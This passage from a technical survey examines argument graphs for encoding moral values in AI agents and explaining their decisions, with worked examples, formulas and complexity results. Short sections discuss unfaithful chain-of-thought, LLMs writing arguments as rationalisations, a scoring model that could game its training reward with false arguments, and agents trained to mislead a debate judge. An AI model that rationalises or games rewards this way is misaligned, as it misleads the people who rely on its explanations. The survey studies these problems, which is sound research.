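CAVA would have an agent reason with its graph as it decides. Other researchers use argument graphs to train an agent, which then acts without them. *AJAR* (2023) applied this approach to distributing energy in smart grids, electricity networks that adjust to supply and demand. Several "judging agents" each grade the learning agent's actions against one moral value. Alcaraz describes the procedure and builds a successor to it in a doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026).

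After each action, the program selects the arguments that apply to the new situation, and each judge computes which of them to accept under the grounded semantics. Some arguments count in favour of the judge's value, some count against it, and some are neutral and only attack others. The judge then gives a score, for which Alcaraz suggests

score = pro / (pro + con), or ½ if no argument for or against is accepted,

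where pro and con are the numbers of accepted arguments on each side. In his illustration, "high gas emissions" counts against environmental sustainability. If that is the only argument that applies, the score is 0. If the neutral argument "not often activated" also applies, it defeats the complaint about emissions, which leaves nothing on either side and a score of ½. An aggregation function merges the judges' scores with the agent's reward for its ordinary task, and the agent learns to collect as much of the resulting number as it can.

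| Step | What the designer chooses | Where a reader finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the situation | Facts to extract, thresholds | Elsewhere, in code |
| Decide which arguments to accept | Arguments, attacks, and which side each argument is on | In the graph |
| Score the action | The formula above, or another | Elsewhere, in code |
| Merge the scores with the task reward | How much each judge counts | Elsewhere, in code |
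| Learn a policy | Training settings | Settings in code, their effects hidden |

Reducing the arguments to a score loses some information. A score of ½ can mean that no argument for or against survived, that one survived on each side, or that ten did. Counting arguments also gives them weights that nobody assigned. Suppose one accepted argument, "low emissions", supports the value and another opposes it. If the designer splits "low emissions" into "low carbon emissions" and "low methane emissions", and both apply, the score rises from ½ to ⅔ although nothing in the world has changed. The reader can see both new arguments, but she has to know the formula to realise that splitting a reason gives it more weight. The software's documentation, *ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent*, describes the formula as a configurable function, so she would have to check the code to see which version is in use.

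Alcaraz calls the aggregation of the judges' outputs "largely arbitrary". If it were a plain average of the task reward and one environmental judge's score, an action that got 1 for the task and 0 from the judge would average 0.5, the same as an action that got 0.5 from both. Whoever chose the average would have decided that enough success at the task makes up for the worst possible environmental verdict. Argument graphs are supposed to make this kind of value judgement visible, but it would not appear in any of them.

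Legibility ends at the learning step. In Q-learning, the method Alcaraz describes, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. Each time it acts, it moves the estimate towards

R + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. An estimate of 7.3 therefore blends the verdicts on many moments with a forecast of many more, and nobody can split it back into accepted arguments. An engineer can still rerun the judges on a single moment and find out why it earned the score it did, which is more than a learned reward model allows. But the agent may also behave badly because it explored too little in training, in which case the graphs are right and the behaviour is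 wrong. And if a graph is wrong, correcting it changes nothing until someone trains the agent again.

So AJAR's graphs produce a reward function, with reasons attached to some of its terms. Work on explaining the resulting behaviour is still at an early stage. *Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, 2026) presents a project for 2026 and 2027 on using argumentation to build and explain reward functions, so that designers who may not be AI experts can define the moral values.

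### A taxi trained by advisers it no longer carries

Alcaraz's own design, π-NoCCHIO, keeps the norms separate from the task for longer, until the agent chooses an action. Models of the stakeholders, called avatars, supply arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. In his main example, an autonomous taxi must not stop on the road. An argument from the taxi company's avatar supports an exception for taxis, and one from the law enforcement avatar attacks that exception if there is a parking spot nearby. The agent gets −1 for breaking a norm that applies, and it tracks expected violations separately from expected task reward. It first narrows its options to the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected task reward. A large fare therefore can't outweigh a violation, as it could if both counted toward a single reward. In a test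 on a ten-by-ten grid, the agent quickly learned to avoid violations while earning close to the best possible reward.

Several choices that affect the taxi's behaviour lie outside the graph. The argument "parking spot near" depends on a rule requiring a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free spaces. A passenger on crutches might object to the 40 metres, but she would find that figure only in the rules behind the graph. Alcaraz also suggests that a classifier or a large language model could extract such facts from images or text, in which case there might be no written threshold.

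He also proposes a tolerance margin for designers who find the strict ordering too rigid. His example has three actions. The first has no expected violations and a reward of 10, the second 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15, and the third one expected violation and a reward of 20. The strict rule picks the first. With a margin of 0.3 the agent picks the second, and with a margin of 1 it would pick the third. The argument graphs are identical in all three cases.

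In the grid world, the ban on driving on the pavement has no exceptions, so its graph consists of a single argument. A reader can't tell whether the designer considered an exception for swerving to avoid a child and rejected it, or never thought of one. This is harmless in a world without children, but a graph for a real taxi could have the same gap and look just as tidy.

After training, the operator can remove the avatars from the taxi. Alcaraz recommends this for privacy and suggests that investigators could reconnect them after an accident, ideally only with something like a search warrant. Passengers would then be unable to inspect the taxi's norms, even though somebody had set them out in readable graphs.

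Alcaraz's reason for this is that if stakeholders have to make all their arguments public, a manufacturer may reveal trade secrets or have its own arguments used against it. He expects that some stakeholders would respond by supplying very little. A public graph may therefore leave out more than a private one, and omissions are harder for readers to notice than other errors.

### Where do the starting weights come from?

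In gradual argumentation, each argument starts with a base score, here between 0 and 1. Supporting arguments raise its final strength and attacking arguments lower it. This gives a graded verdict, which is less crude than a strict ranking of values, but someone has to supply the base scores.

Civit and colleagues show how much depends on the arguments' starting scores, using the case of a robot that feeds a person who can't eat unaided. The robot must choose between a slow and a fast pace based on six arguments, which concern matters including boredom, stress, a niece's visit and the risk of swallowing problems. If every argument starts at 0.5, the fast pace wins by 0.505 to 0.5. If the arguments about safety start highest and those about enjoyment lowest, the slow pace wins.

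People find it hard to give such numbers directly, so Civit and colleagues let the user put the arguments in order and say where one is much more important than the next. Their method then measures how far down the order each argument is. The top arguments have distance d = 1. Each ordinary step down adds δ and each "much more" step adds a larger amount, Δ. If D is the distance of the lowest arguments, then

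base score = low + (high − low) · (D − d) / (D − 1),

where high and low are the scores the designer has chosen for the two ends.

In one of their examples, the user considers safety much more important than relaxation, and relaxation more important than enjoyment. With δ = 1, Δ = 3 and base scores ranging from 0.2 to 0.8, the distances are 1 for safety, 4 for relaxation and 5 for enjoyment, which gives them base scores of 0.8, 0.35 and 0.2.

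The graph shows the 0.35 but not the assumption behind it, that "much more" means three times as much. If it meant one and a half times, the same user with the same ordering would get 0.44. In the example the robot checks the ratio with the user, which is good practice, but Civit and colleagues set the range arbitrarily. They also make every ordinary step the same size, though someone who ranks avoiding pain above avoiding boredom, and avoiding boredom above having a favourite spoon, probably doesn't mean that the two steps are equal.

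Civit and colleagues generated 30,000 random combinations of orderings and settings to test how much these settings matter. The user's ordering mostly determined which pace the robot chose, but the settings sometimes reversed the choice. The semantics, the rule for computing final strengths, also mattered. Of the three common rules, Quadratic Energy and Euler-based agreed in 96% to 98% of cases, but DF-QuAD agreed with either of them in only 81% to 85%. So switching to DF-QuAD would change how fast the robot feeds the patient in roughly one in six cases, even with the same arguments, preferences and settings. Because the inputs were random, this figure is weak evidence of how often real patients would notice. But a reader who has checked every argument and base score still can't be sure of the verdict without knowing which rule the robot uses.

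### A judge that nobody can read

In the systems so far, a formula weighs the arguments, and a reader can look it up. In 2024, researchers tried giving that job to a neural network. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, trained an agent to recommend treatments for sepsis, using hospital records of 18,585 patients. Two further agents debate each recommendation. One argues for it and the other for a rival treatment, and they take turns citing measurements from the patient's record, three each. A neural network reads the six measurements and decides which treatment they justify better. The agent's reward is

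(1 − λ) · clinical reward + λ · debate reward,

so λ determines how much being justifiable counts relative to the clinical reward.

A doctor could read the six measurements easily, but she could not learn from them why the network counts them in favour of more fluids rather than less. The debate has no written attacks, value labels or ranking. Sukovic and Radanovic trained the network on artificial comparisons, assuming that the treatment a clinician actually gave was always better justified than a randomly chosen alternative. This is a large assumption about what makes a treatment justified, and a doctor would not find it in any of the debates.

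The judge's accuracy depended heavily on which evidence it saw. It identified the clinician's treatment 65% of the time from six random measurements, and nearly 90% of the time when the trained agents chose the six. Sukovic and Radanovic then trained opponents to mislead the judge. These opponents cut the judge's accuracy to 38% when the evidence came from an agent that had never practised against an opponent, but accuracy stayed at about 85% when it came from agents trained through debate. Debate made the evidence harder to refute but left the judge as opaque as before. Sukovic and Radanovic also concede that arguments are difficult to define, and that they used measurements partly because doing so was easy.

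A system can learn from a judge in a way that leaves what it has learned open to inspection. The agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) receives feedback case by case and uses it to update an explicit set of reasons and priorities. In one example, a judge first teaches it to prioritize rescuing people from the water over making sure it doesn't push anyone off a bridge, and later feedback reverses the order. Before the reversal, anyone who read the agent's priorities could have seen that rescue came first.

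## How does an argument-based system explain why it accepted an argument?

A reader who can see the whole graph still has to work out which parts of it produced the verdict. Computational argumentation traditionally explains a verdict as the outcome of a dispute. A proponent puts forward an argument, an opponent attacks it, and the argument stands if the proponent can answer every attack. A program can play both sides and show the result.

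For a plain Dung framework, the rules are:

1. The proponent opens with the argument in question.
2. The opponent may reply to any of the proponent's arguments with any argument that attacks it.
3. The proponent must answer each attack with an argument that attacks the attacker, and may not use an argument that the opponent also uses.
4. The proponent loses if there is an attack with no answer.

A dispute tree contains all the opponent's possible moves, with one answer to each. *Web-based Argumentation* (2016) describes such a tree informally as a way to construct a winning strategy for the proponent. If the proponent wins, the proponent's arguments in the tree form an admissible set, so the tree proves the verdict as well as explaining it. The tree may leave out most of what the system accepted. *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (2014) uses trees of this kind to explain an argument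 by an admissible fragment of the accepted set.

In the insulin case without a ranking, the proponent opens with A, that the diabetic may take the insulin because her life depends on it. The opponent replies with B, that the insulin is the owner's property. The proponent answers with C, that she may take it if she replaces it, and the opponent replies with D, that she need not replace it if she is too poor. Nothing attacks D, so the proponent loses.

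If the graph contains a cycle, the dispute may never end. In the case of two diabetics who both need a single dose, the players can repeat the same two opposing arguments forever. The proponent wins under the preferred semantics because they always have an answer, but not under the grounded semantics, which requires every line of the dispute to end. The explanation therefore has to state which semantics the system used.

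### Answering with a ranking

Bench-Capon notes that a ranking of values can also defend an argument in a value-based argumentation framework. The proponent can therefore use the ranking to dismiss an attack, and the opponent can use it to dismiss the proponent's replies.

| Ranking | How the dispute over A goes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life above property | The opponent plays B, which fails because A promotes life and B promotes property | A stands without help |
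| Property above life | The opponent plays B, which succeeds. The proponent answers with C. The opponent plays D against C, which fails because C promotes property and D promotes life | A stands because of C |
| None | B, C and D all succeed, and the proponent has no answer to D | A falls |

A is accepted under either ranking, but for different reasons, which matters if the facts change. Suppose a national shortage makes replacement impossible, and someone adds this as a factual argument against C. Every audience ranks fact first, so the new argument defeats C. The audience that puts property first relied on C to answer B, so it now rejects A, while the audience that puts life first never relied on C and still accepts A.

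A program could instead delete the failed attacks before the dispute begins. If life ranks first, the tree would then contain only A. This would be a valid proof but a poor explanation, because it would omit the owner's property and the ranking that overrode it. A reader who disagreed with the ranking wouldn't learn that it had made a difference. So the explanation should show each failed attack and name the ranking that stopped it. Showing that A is accepted under every ranking requires a separate dispute for each one, unless several rankings lead to the same dispute, and the number of rankings grows quickly with the number of values.

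### Which arguments did the work?

Printing the whole accepted set would be the simplest explanation, but the set usually includes arguments that aren't needed to explain why the system accepted a particular one. Thimm (2022), in *Revisiting initial sets in abstract argumentation*, gives an example in which eight admissible sets contain an argument e. The largest has five members, but e needs only one other argument, i, to defend it. The other three are arguments that the system can accept at the same time.

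Fan and Toni's notion of related admissibility leaves out accepted arguments that are irrelevant to the one being explained. An argument X defends an argument Y if X is Y, if X attacks an attacker of Y, or if X defends another argument that defends Y. An admissible set is related admissible if all its members defend the same argument in the set, called its topic. In the insulin case, when property ranks above life, the accepted set is {A, C, D}. D does not defend A, but {A, C} is a related admissible set with A as its topic. When life ranks above property, {A} alone is enough to explain why A was accepted.

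The set {A, C} doesn't show which argument depends on which. Thimm builds accepted sets in steps. Each step chooses a smallest non-empty admissible set and removes it along with everything it attacks, and the next step works on what remains. Lars Bengel, in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023), points out that these steps show the order in which the arguments must be accepted. When property ranks first, C must come before A because A has no defence against B until C removes B.

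Someone who wants to overturn a verdict needs to know which arguments could be removed without changing it. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2020) defines two notions that help. Both concern only relevant arguments, those that directly or indirectly attack or defend the argument in question.

- A set of arguments is **sufficient** for accepting A if it contains no internal conflict and defends A against all its attackers.
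- An argument is **necessary** for accepting A if no admissible set contains A without it.

When property is ranked first, {C} is sufficient for A and C is also necessary, so a single successful objection to C removes the diabetic's permission. In Borg and Bex's example, relettered here, an argument p can be accepted in more than one way. Its only attacker is q, which both r and s attack. r can defend itself against its own attacker, but s needs u to defend it. So {r} and {s, u} are each sufficient for p, but none of r, s and u is necessary. Refuting r therefore leaves p accepted, because s and u still defend it.

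Borg and Bex also list {s} alone as sufficient. This conflicts with their result that every sufficient set is admissible, because s needs u to defend it against its attacker. A critic given only {s} as an explanation wouldn't know to check u, the weak point of that route.

### Explaining a refusal

People probably ask for reasons most often when a system has turned them down. Borg and Bex explain a rejection by listing every direct or indirect attacker of the rejected argument that the accepted set doesn't attack. Without a ranking, the accepted set in the insulin case is {B, D}. B attacks A, and D attacks A's defender C. The accepted set attacks neither B nor D, so both are listed as the explanation for rejecting A. They call an argument necessary for a rejection if removing it would get the rejected argument accepted. Both B and D are necessary, so the diabetic could try to refute either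 one.

Her third option, which this explanation omits, is to ask the operator to rank life and property, since A is accepted under either ranking. The definitions of necessity and sufficiency apply only to arguments, not rankings, so a system that uses a VAF has to report the ranking separately.

A dispute tree can also explain why an argument was rejected, if it shows the best defence that could be made for it. *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (2022) constructs such trees and calls them best-effort trees. The proponent makes every available reply, and the tree leaves as few attacks as possible unanswered, so the reader can see where the defence failed.

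Two audiences can also reject the same argument for different reasons. In a later version of his insulin story, Bench-Capon makes the owner a pharmacist who doesn't need the insulin herself. The argument that a person may use someone else's property to save their own life fails whether the audience ranks life or property first. If life comes first, the opponent objects that another diabetic may depend on the pharmacist's supply. The proponent answers that she is well stocked, but the opponent replies that the person who took the insulin couldn't have known this. If property comes first, the opponent insists on compensation, and the proponent's plea of poverty fails because it promotes life, which this audience ranks below property. If the system reported only that the argument fails for everyone, a person who put property first might needlessly check the pharmacist's stock.

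### Why this and not that?

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, draw on work in philosophy and psychology suggesting that people who ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind. In the insulin case, someone might ask why the system accepted A and not B. If property ranks first, the answer to both halves of the question is C, which defeats B and so defends A. If life ranks first, the question is mistaken, because the system accepts B too.

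Yin and colleagues work with gradual argumentation, so they ask why one argument ended up stronger than another. In their example, a system classifies an animal as a zebra, a horse or a tiger from two features, having stripes and being a herbivore. Every argument starts with a strength of 0.5. Both features support "zebra". Under the DF-QuAD rule, their combined support is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which raises the strength of "zebra" to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. For "horse", the support from being a herbivore and the attack from having stripes cancel out, so its strength stays at 0.5.

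The simplest way to measure an argument's influence on this contrast is to remove it:

contrast score = (gap with the argument) − (gap without it).

Without the stripes, zebra and horse would both score 0.75, so the whole gap of 0.375 is due to the stripes. Without the herbivore argument, zebra would score 0.75 and horse 0.25, which would widen the gap to 0.5, so this argument's score is 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125. Being a herbivore supports "zebra" but counts slightly against "zebra rather than horse", because "horse" has a lower score without that support and gains more from it.

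There are other ways to assign credit. A gradient score measures how strongly the result responds to a tiny change in an argument's starting score. A Shapley score averages the effect of adding the argument to every possible smaller version of the graph. Yin and colleagues show that only the removal method guarantees that deleting an argument with a positive score will narrow the winner's lead. Deleting the argument with the highest Shapley score may therefore not narrow it. An interface that highlights "the most important argument" should state which measure it uses.

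### What the explanations are faithful to

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the output. If a program decides by evaluating an argument graph, a correctly computed dispute tree is exactly faithful, because the tree and the verdict follow from the same definitions and anyone can recompute both. Chain-of-thought explanations, in which a language model writes out reasoning steps before answering, are not guaranteed to be faithful. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) cites evidence that these steps can omit factors that affected the answer.

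But the explanation is exact only about how the verdict follows from the graph. It doesn't cover why the graph contains the arguments it does, or whether a system trained from the graph acts for the same reasons.

### When a language model writes the arguments

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that judges whether claims are true. A language model writes an argument for the claim and one against it, and in a deeper version also writes arguments for and against each of those. The model then scores each argument. The DF-QuAD rule computes the claim's final strength, and the system answers "true" if this is above 0.5. Freedman and colleagues call the resulting graph of arguments a faithful explanation, because the verdict follows from it by a fixed calculation.

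Their opening example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking one 0.70, and the claim ends up at 0.75. If the support s exceeds the attack a, DF-QuAD computes

final strength = b + (1 − b)(s − a),

where b is the claim's starting score. From a neutral start of 0.5, the two arguments would raise the claim only to 0.575. To reach 0.75, it must have started at about 0.71, so the model's own confidence in the claim contributed much more to the verdict than the two arguments did.

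The experiments suggest that the system's accuracy generally depends a lot on this confidence. Freedman and colleagues compared starting the claim at a score of 0.5 with letting the model supply the starting score. With one argument on each side, the model's own score gave higher accuracy in 21 of 22 comparisons, with an average gain of between five and six percentage points. GPT-4o, for instance, judged 74% of medical claims correctly from a neutral start, 83% with its own starting score, and 85% when simply asked. These models are old now, and newer ones may write better arguments. But in these tests, the more accurate version's explanation included an unexplained number for how plausible the model found the claim.

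The arguments' scores have the same problem. *MArgE* (2025), a successor that combines several language models, notes that in the original system the model scored its own arguments. A reader can see that an argument got 0.85 but not why it didn't get 0.6. The model may also have produced the argument as a rationalisation. If it rated a claim false because of a pattern in its training data, it could still write a plausible historical objection, and the graph would correctly show that objection lowering the claim's strength.

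Even so, an exact account of a bad calculation can help a user find the fault. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system rejected a true claim because a fallacious attacking argument had a score of 0.9. When a user cut the score to 0.5, the verdict changed to "true".

Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the score of an opposing argument never increases it. But changing a score may have no effect. If one attacker has strength 1, the combined attack is 1 whatever the other attackers' scores are, so a user who exposes one of the others as nonsense will see no change in the claim's strength.

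A later system removes one of these weaknesses but may introduce another. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) fix the claim's starting score at 0.5, so the model can no longer influence that score. They train one model to write arguments and another to score them. They report that the system beats earlier argumentative methods on two datasets and is competitive with models that answer directly. They also claim "procedural faithfulness by construction".

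The claim holds for the procedure, but the training mainly rewards correct verdicts. If a claim is true, the writer gets the maximum reward of 100 when the claim's strength reaches a threshold β, and 200 × strength / β − 100 when it doesn't. With β at 0.6, a strength of 0.3 earns 0. A false argument that pushes a true claim over the threshold earns as much as a sound one. The scoring model sees the claim along with each argument, so it could learn to judge the claim directly and give high scores to arguments for whichever side it favours. Freedman and colleagues add optional penalties for scoring paraphrases differently and for departing from a given ranking of arguments. These penalties make the scores more consistent but don't rule out this shortcut.

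ArgEval, the system that Dejl and colleagues built to recommend brain tumour treatments, records which clinical guideline passages mention each treatment, so a doctor can compare its arguments with their source. A language model reads the guidelines and builds one general graph of arguments for each treatment. For a particular patient, the program drops the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet. For instance, one attacking argument applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning.

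The model still makes mistakes. When building the list of treatments, it listed lomustine separately, although it belonged under a type of chemotherapy already on the list. Dejl and colleagues say this had no effect on the rest of the pipeline. A more serious error could occur when the system extracts the patient's details from a case description. If it recorded a functioning score of 40 for a patient who scored 70, the explanation would still follow from the graph but would not apply to that patient. ArgEval lets users inspect and correct these details, which is at least as important as letting them inspect the arguments.

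### When the graph was only the teacher

If an agent is trained with an argument graph but then acts without it, a dispute tree explains the agent's reward rather than its action. AJAR's judges work this way. Freedman and colleagues' 2026 paper describes two other systems that use arguments in training: Gao and Toni (2014) used them to shape rewards in a simulated game with several agents, and Ward and colleagues (2022) used them in place of human feedback in a maze.

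Suppose engineers use the insulin graph, with property ranked first, to train a household robot. Every house in training is near an open pharmacy, so C always applies and the robot gets full reward for fetching a neighbour's insulin. It may learn only that fetching insulin in an emergency is rewarded. In a remote house where nobody can replace the insulin, C no longer applies and the graph would reject A, but the robot might take the insulin anyway. If that rule is all the robot learned, a dispute tree that cites C would give the wrong reason for its behaviour even in the training houses.

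Drawing a separate graph to describe the trained robot would not restore the guarantee. Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, use the term "approximated" for systems in which an argumentation model mirrors a learned one, or the reverse, at a chosen level of detail. A dispute tree would explain the separate graph exactly, but its accuracy about the robot would depend on how closely the graph matched the robot.

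Engineers can test the match by changing the facts that an argument depends on. They could close the pharmacy in the simulation and see whether the robot still takes the insulin. If it does, C was not its reason, but if it stops, they have evidence that replacement matters to its decision, at least in houses like the ones they tested.

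## How large do these explanations become, and how hard are they to compute?

The insulin graph has four arguments and two rankings, so a reader can work through every dispute about it on paper. A specification for a real system might have hundreds of arguments and ten values. The length of its explanations and the time needed to compute them depend mostly on what the reader asks.

The verdict under one strict ranking of values is the easiest to compute. Bench-Capon shows that such a ranking gives exactly one preferred extension, provided that no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments with the same value. Every cycle then includes at least two values, so somewhere in it an argument attacks another whose value ranks higher. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. The step-by-step procedure for graphs without cycles then gives the verdict. Each round settles at least one argument, so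 a graph with 1,000 arguments needs at most 1,000 rounds.

Cycles within a value can make the number of outcomes grow exponentially. Suppose ten clinics each have one dose of insulin and three diabetics who need it. Each clinic contributes three arguments, one per patient, which all promote life and attack each other. A preferred extension picks one patient at each clinic, so these 30 arguments have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 preferred extensions. Printing them all would be useless, but "each clinic treats one of its three patients" describes them completely.

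The format can also make an explanation long when there is only one outcome. Suppose two arguments attack A and a single argument answers both. Two more arguments then attack that answer, and the pattern continues for ten rounds. The graph has 31 arguments, but the dispute tree has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches because it must include both of the opponent's possible moves in each round. A program could instead give a 31-line proof that lists each argument once, with the reason for accepting or rejecting it.

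### Asking about every ranking

Finding out how a verdict depends on the ranking is much harder. Ten values have 10! = 3,628,800 strict rankings. A computer that takes a millisecond per ranking could check them all in about an hour, which may be acceptable for an occasional audit. With 15 values, the same check would take about 41 years.

Computer scientists describe this kind of difficulty with classes of yes/no questions. A question is in the class NP if every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly (in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). NP-complete questions are the hardest in that class. Nobody has found a method that answers them quickly in every case, and most researchers believe there isn't one. For coNP-complete questions, the "no" answers have short evidence instead.

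Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, credit Dunne and Bench-Capon with the two main results for VAFs. Deciding whether an argument is accepted under some ranking is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is accepted under every ranking is coNP-complete. A single ranking under which the argument is accepted proves a yes answer to the first question, and a single ranking under which it is rejected proves a no answer to the second.

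One ranking that rejects an argument is enough to show that it is not objectively acceptable. Showing that an argument is objectively acceptable can be harder, because some graphs have no short proof unless NP equals coNP, which few researchers expect.

An example from Kim and colleagues shows that intuition can be a poor guide even with three values. Six arguments concern a city development project. Two promote sustainability (s₁, s₂), two promote economics (e₁, e₂) and two promote traffic (t₁, t₂). s₂ attacks s₁, s₁ attacks e₂ and t₁, e₁ attacks e₂, e₂ attacks s₂, and t₂ attacks e₁.

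| Ranking, highest first | Accepted set |
| --- | --- |
| Sustainability, economics, traffic | {s₂, e₁, t₁, t₂} |
| Sustainability, traffic, economics | {s₂, e₂, t₁, t₂} |
| Economics, sustainability, traffic | {s₂, e₁, t₁, t₂} |
| Economics, traffic, sustainability | {s₂, e₁, t₁, t₂} |
| Traffic, sustainability, economics | {s₂, e₂, t₁, t₂} |
| Traffic, economics, sustainability | {s₁, e₂, t₁, t₂} |

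Both traffic arguments are objectively acceptable. The surprise is s₁, which promotes sustainability but stands only when sustainability comes last.

Kim and colleagues' method explains this without going through the table. The attacker of s₁, s₂, promotes the same value as s₁, so no ranking can stop that attack, and e₂ must defeat s₂. That requires economics to rank above sustainability. But e₁ attacks e₂, again within one value, so t₂ must defeat e₁, which requires traffic to rank above economics. The search ends there because nothing attacks t₂. The chain s₁, s₂, e₂, e₁, t₂ contains both the defence of s₁ and the ranking it requires. Kim and colleagues call such a chain a certifying path. If at most two arguments share each value, an argument is subjectively acceptable exactly when it has a certifying path. The explanation is then a single line of dispute instead of a branching tree, because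 the opponent never has more than one possible move.

### Which graphs are easier?

Finding a certifying path can still be hard. Dunne conjectured that the questions about rankings would become easy if at most two arguments shared a value, but Kim and colleagues disproved this. They also found several restrictions that make the questions easier.

| Restriction on the graph | Questions about some or every ranking |
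| --- | --- |
| One argument per value | Trivial |
| At most two arguments per value | Still hard |
| At most two per value, and the arguments split into two groups with no attacks inside either group | Quick |
| At most three per value, and the attacks form a tree | Still hard |
| Tree-like even after adding a link between every two arguments that share a value | Quick, in time proportional to the size of the graph |

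Some restrictions are too strong to be useful, such as allowing only one argument per value. Every argument is then subjectively acceptable, because an audience can rank that argument's value first, and objectively acceptable only if nothing attacks it. Such a graph can't represent an argument that needs defending.

The last row shows why computation can be hard even when the graph looks simple. Two arguments with no attack between them may still depend on each other if they share a value, because moving that value up or down the ranking affects both. Kim and colleagues therefore add links between such arguments before measuring how close the graph is to a tree.

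That restriction fits value specifications badly. If 40 arguments promote life, the added links join each of them to the other 39, and the result is nothing like a tree. But a specification with 40 arguments per value may well have only four values, and a computer can try all 24 rankings. The hardest cases are probably those with many values and several arguments for each.

Trying rankings can also take less work than the factorial suggests. Two values need comparing only if an argument for one attacks an argument for the other. If ten values form a chain in which only neighbours attack each other, there are nine comparisons to settle, which gives 2⁹ = 512 cases to check instead of 3.6 million. All these hardness results concern the worst graphs of a given size, so a graph that someone builds in practice may still be quick to solve.

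### The price of the shortest explanation

People usually prefer a short explanation, and a program could look for the shortest one. Niskanen and Järvisalo (2020), in *Smallest Explanations and Diagnoses of Rejection in Abstract Argumentation*, studied how hard this is when a plain Dung framework rejects an argument. They distinguish two things a program might report:

- An **explanation** is a set of arguments that is enough to keep the argument out, whichever of the graph's other arguments are put back alongside it.
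- A **diagnosis** is a set of arguments whose removal would get the argument accepted.

In the insulin case without a ranking, the smallest explanation for rejecting A is {B, D}. B alone isn't enough, because adding C would get A accepted. The smallest diagnoses are {B} and {D}, since removing either one also gets A accepted.

Niskanen and Järvisalo prove that deciding whether a diagnosis of at most a given size exists is NP-complete. If someone proposes arguments to delete and an accepted set that results, a computer can quickly check both. The same question about explanations is harder. It is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP, where even checking a proposed answer can be a coNP problem. To confirm that {B, D} is an explanation, a program has to establish that no combination of the other arguments would get A accepted, and a large graph may have an enormous number of combinations.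 Finding the shortest explanation, which is the quickest to read, can therefore take the most computation.

Niskanen and Järvisalo's experiments were more encouraging. On 211 cases from an argumentation competition, with half an hour allowed for each, their method found a smallest explanation in over 80%. An earlier program managed about 40% when the explanations consisted of arguments and about 20% when they consisted of attacks. Some of the smallest explanations had more than 4,000 elements, which is too long for anyone to want to read. But every explanation with more than 50 elements came from one family of artificially constructed graphs, and Niskanen and Järvisalo suspect that those have a more compact description. None of the graphs was a value specification written for people, so the results are better evidence of how the algorithms perform than of how long a typical explanation would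 be.

Rejecting an argument is harder to justify than accepting it when the question is whether it belongs to at least one admissible set. Acceptance can be justified by presenting such a set, which anyone can check, but rejection requires a proof that none exists. Niskanen and Järvisalo note that these proofs can be exponentially large and still give little idea of why the argument was rejected. This difference disappears for a VAF with a strict ranking and no cycle within a value, because the same short procedure can establish either answer.

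*Rejection in Abstract Argumentation* (Fichte, Hecher and colleagues, 2024) studies argument graphs in which each argument carries a logical condition that can count against accepting it. With the simplest conditions, deciding whether an argument can be accepted is still NP-complete, but more expressive conditions move the problem into higher complexity classes. Adding detailed exceptions to a graph can therefore make acceptance harder to compute, though the result doesn't show that ordinary argument graphs have the same problem.

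The shortest explanation may also be the wrong one to give a critic. In the relettered example from Borg and Bex, either r alone or s and u together can defend p. A program that minimises the number of arguments will report only {r}. A critic who sees only {r} might work to refute r without defeating p, because s and u still defend it. Seeing both defences would help her more, since she has to refute r and at least one of s and u. A user who just wants to know why the system accepted p may be content with {r}.

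### How much can solvers manage?

The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) tests general-purpose programs on large graphs. *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which used 322 graphs of at least 100 arguments each and gave each program 20 minutes per graph. A program's score is its average running time, with each failure to finish counted as 2,400 seconds.

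According to ICCMA's *Results and Data*, the best program, mu-toksia, scored about 88 when asked whether an argument belonged to at least one preferred extension. Even if failures accounted for that whole score, it failed on at most 11 of the 322 graphs. It also did best when asked whether an argument belonged to every preferred extension, where its score of 127 means at most 17 failures. In a separate track, programs had only a minute and didn't have to guarantee correct answers. The best ones answered the same two questions correctly for 304 and 306 graphs.

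These are good results for NP-complete and harder problems. Graphs that people write by hand will often be smaller than the smallest graph in the competition. But none of the tasks involved values, so we can't tell from these results how well programs would check every ranking.

The competition also shows that solvers have bugs. One track changes the graph between queries, much as a designer would while correcting a specification. Only two programs entered it, and they disagreed about one case. The ICCMA organisers also marked some of another program's outputs as erroneous. A wrong verdict would invalidate any explanation built on it, so it matters that a reader can check the answer independently. In the main track, programs had to supply an accepted set as evidence for a "yes", and the organisers verified these sets.

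### Letting software ask the questions

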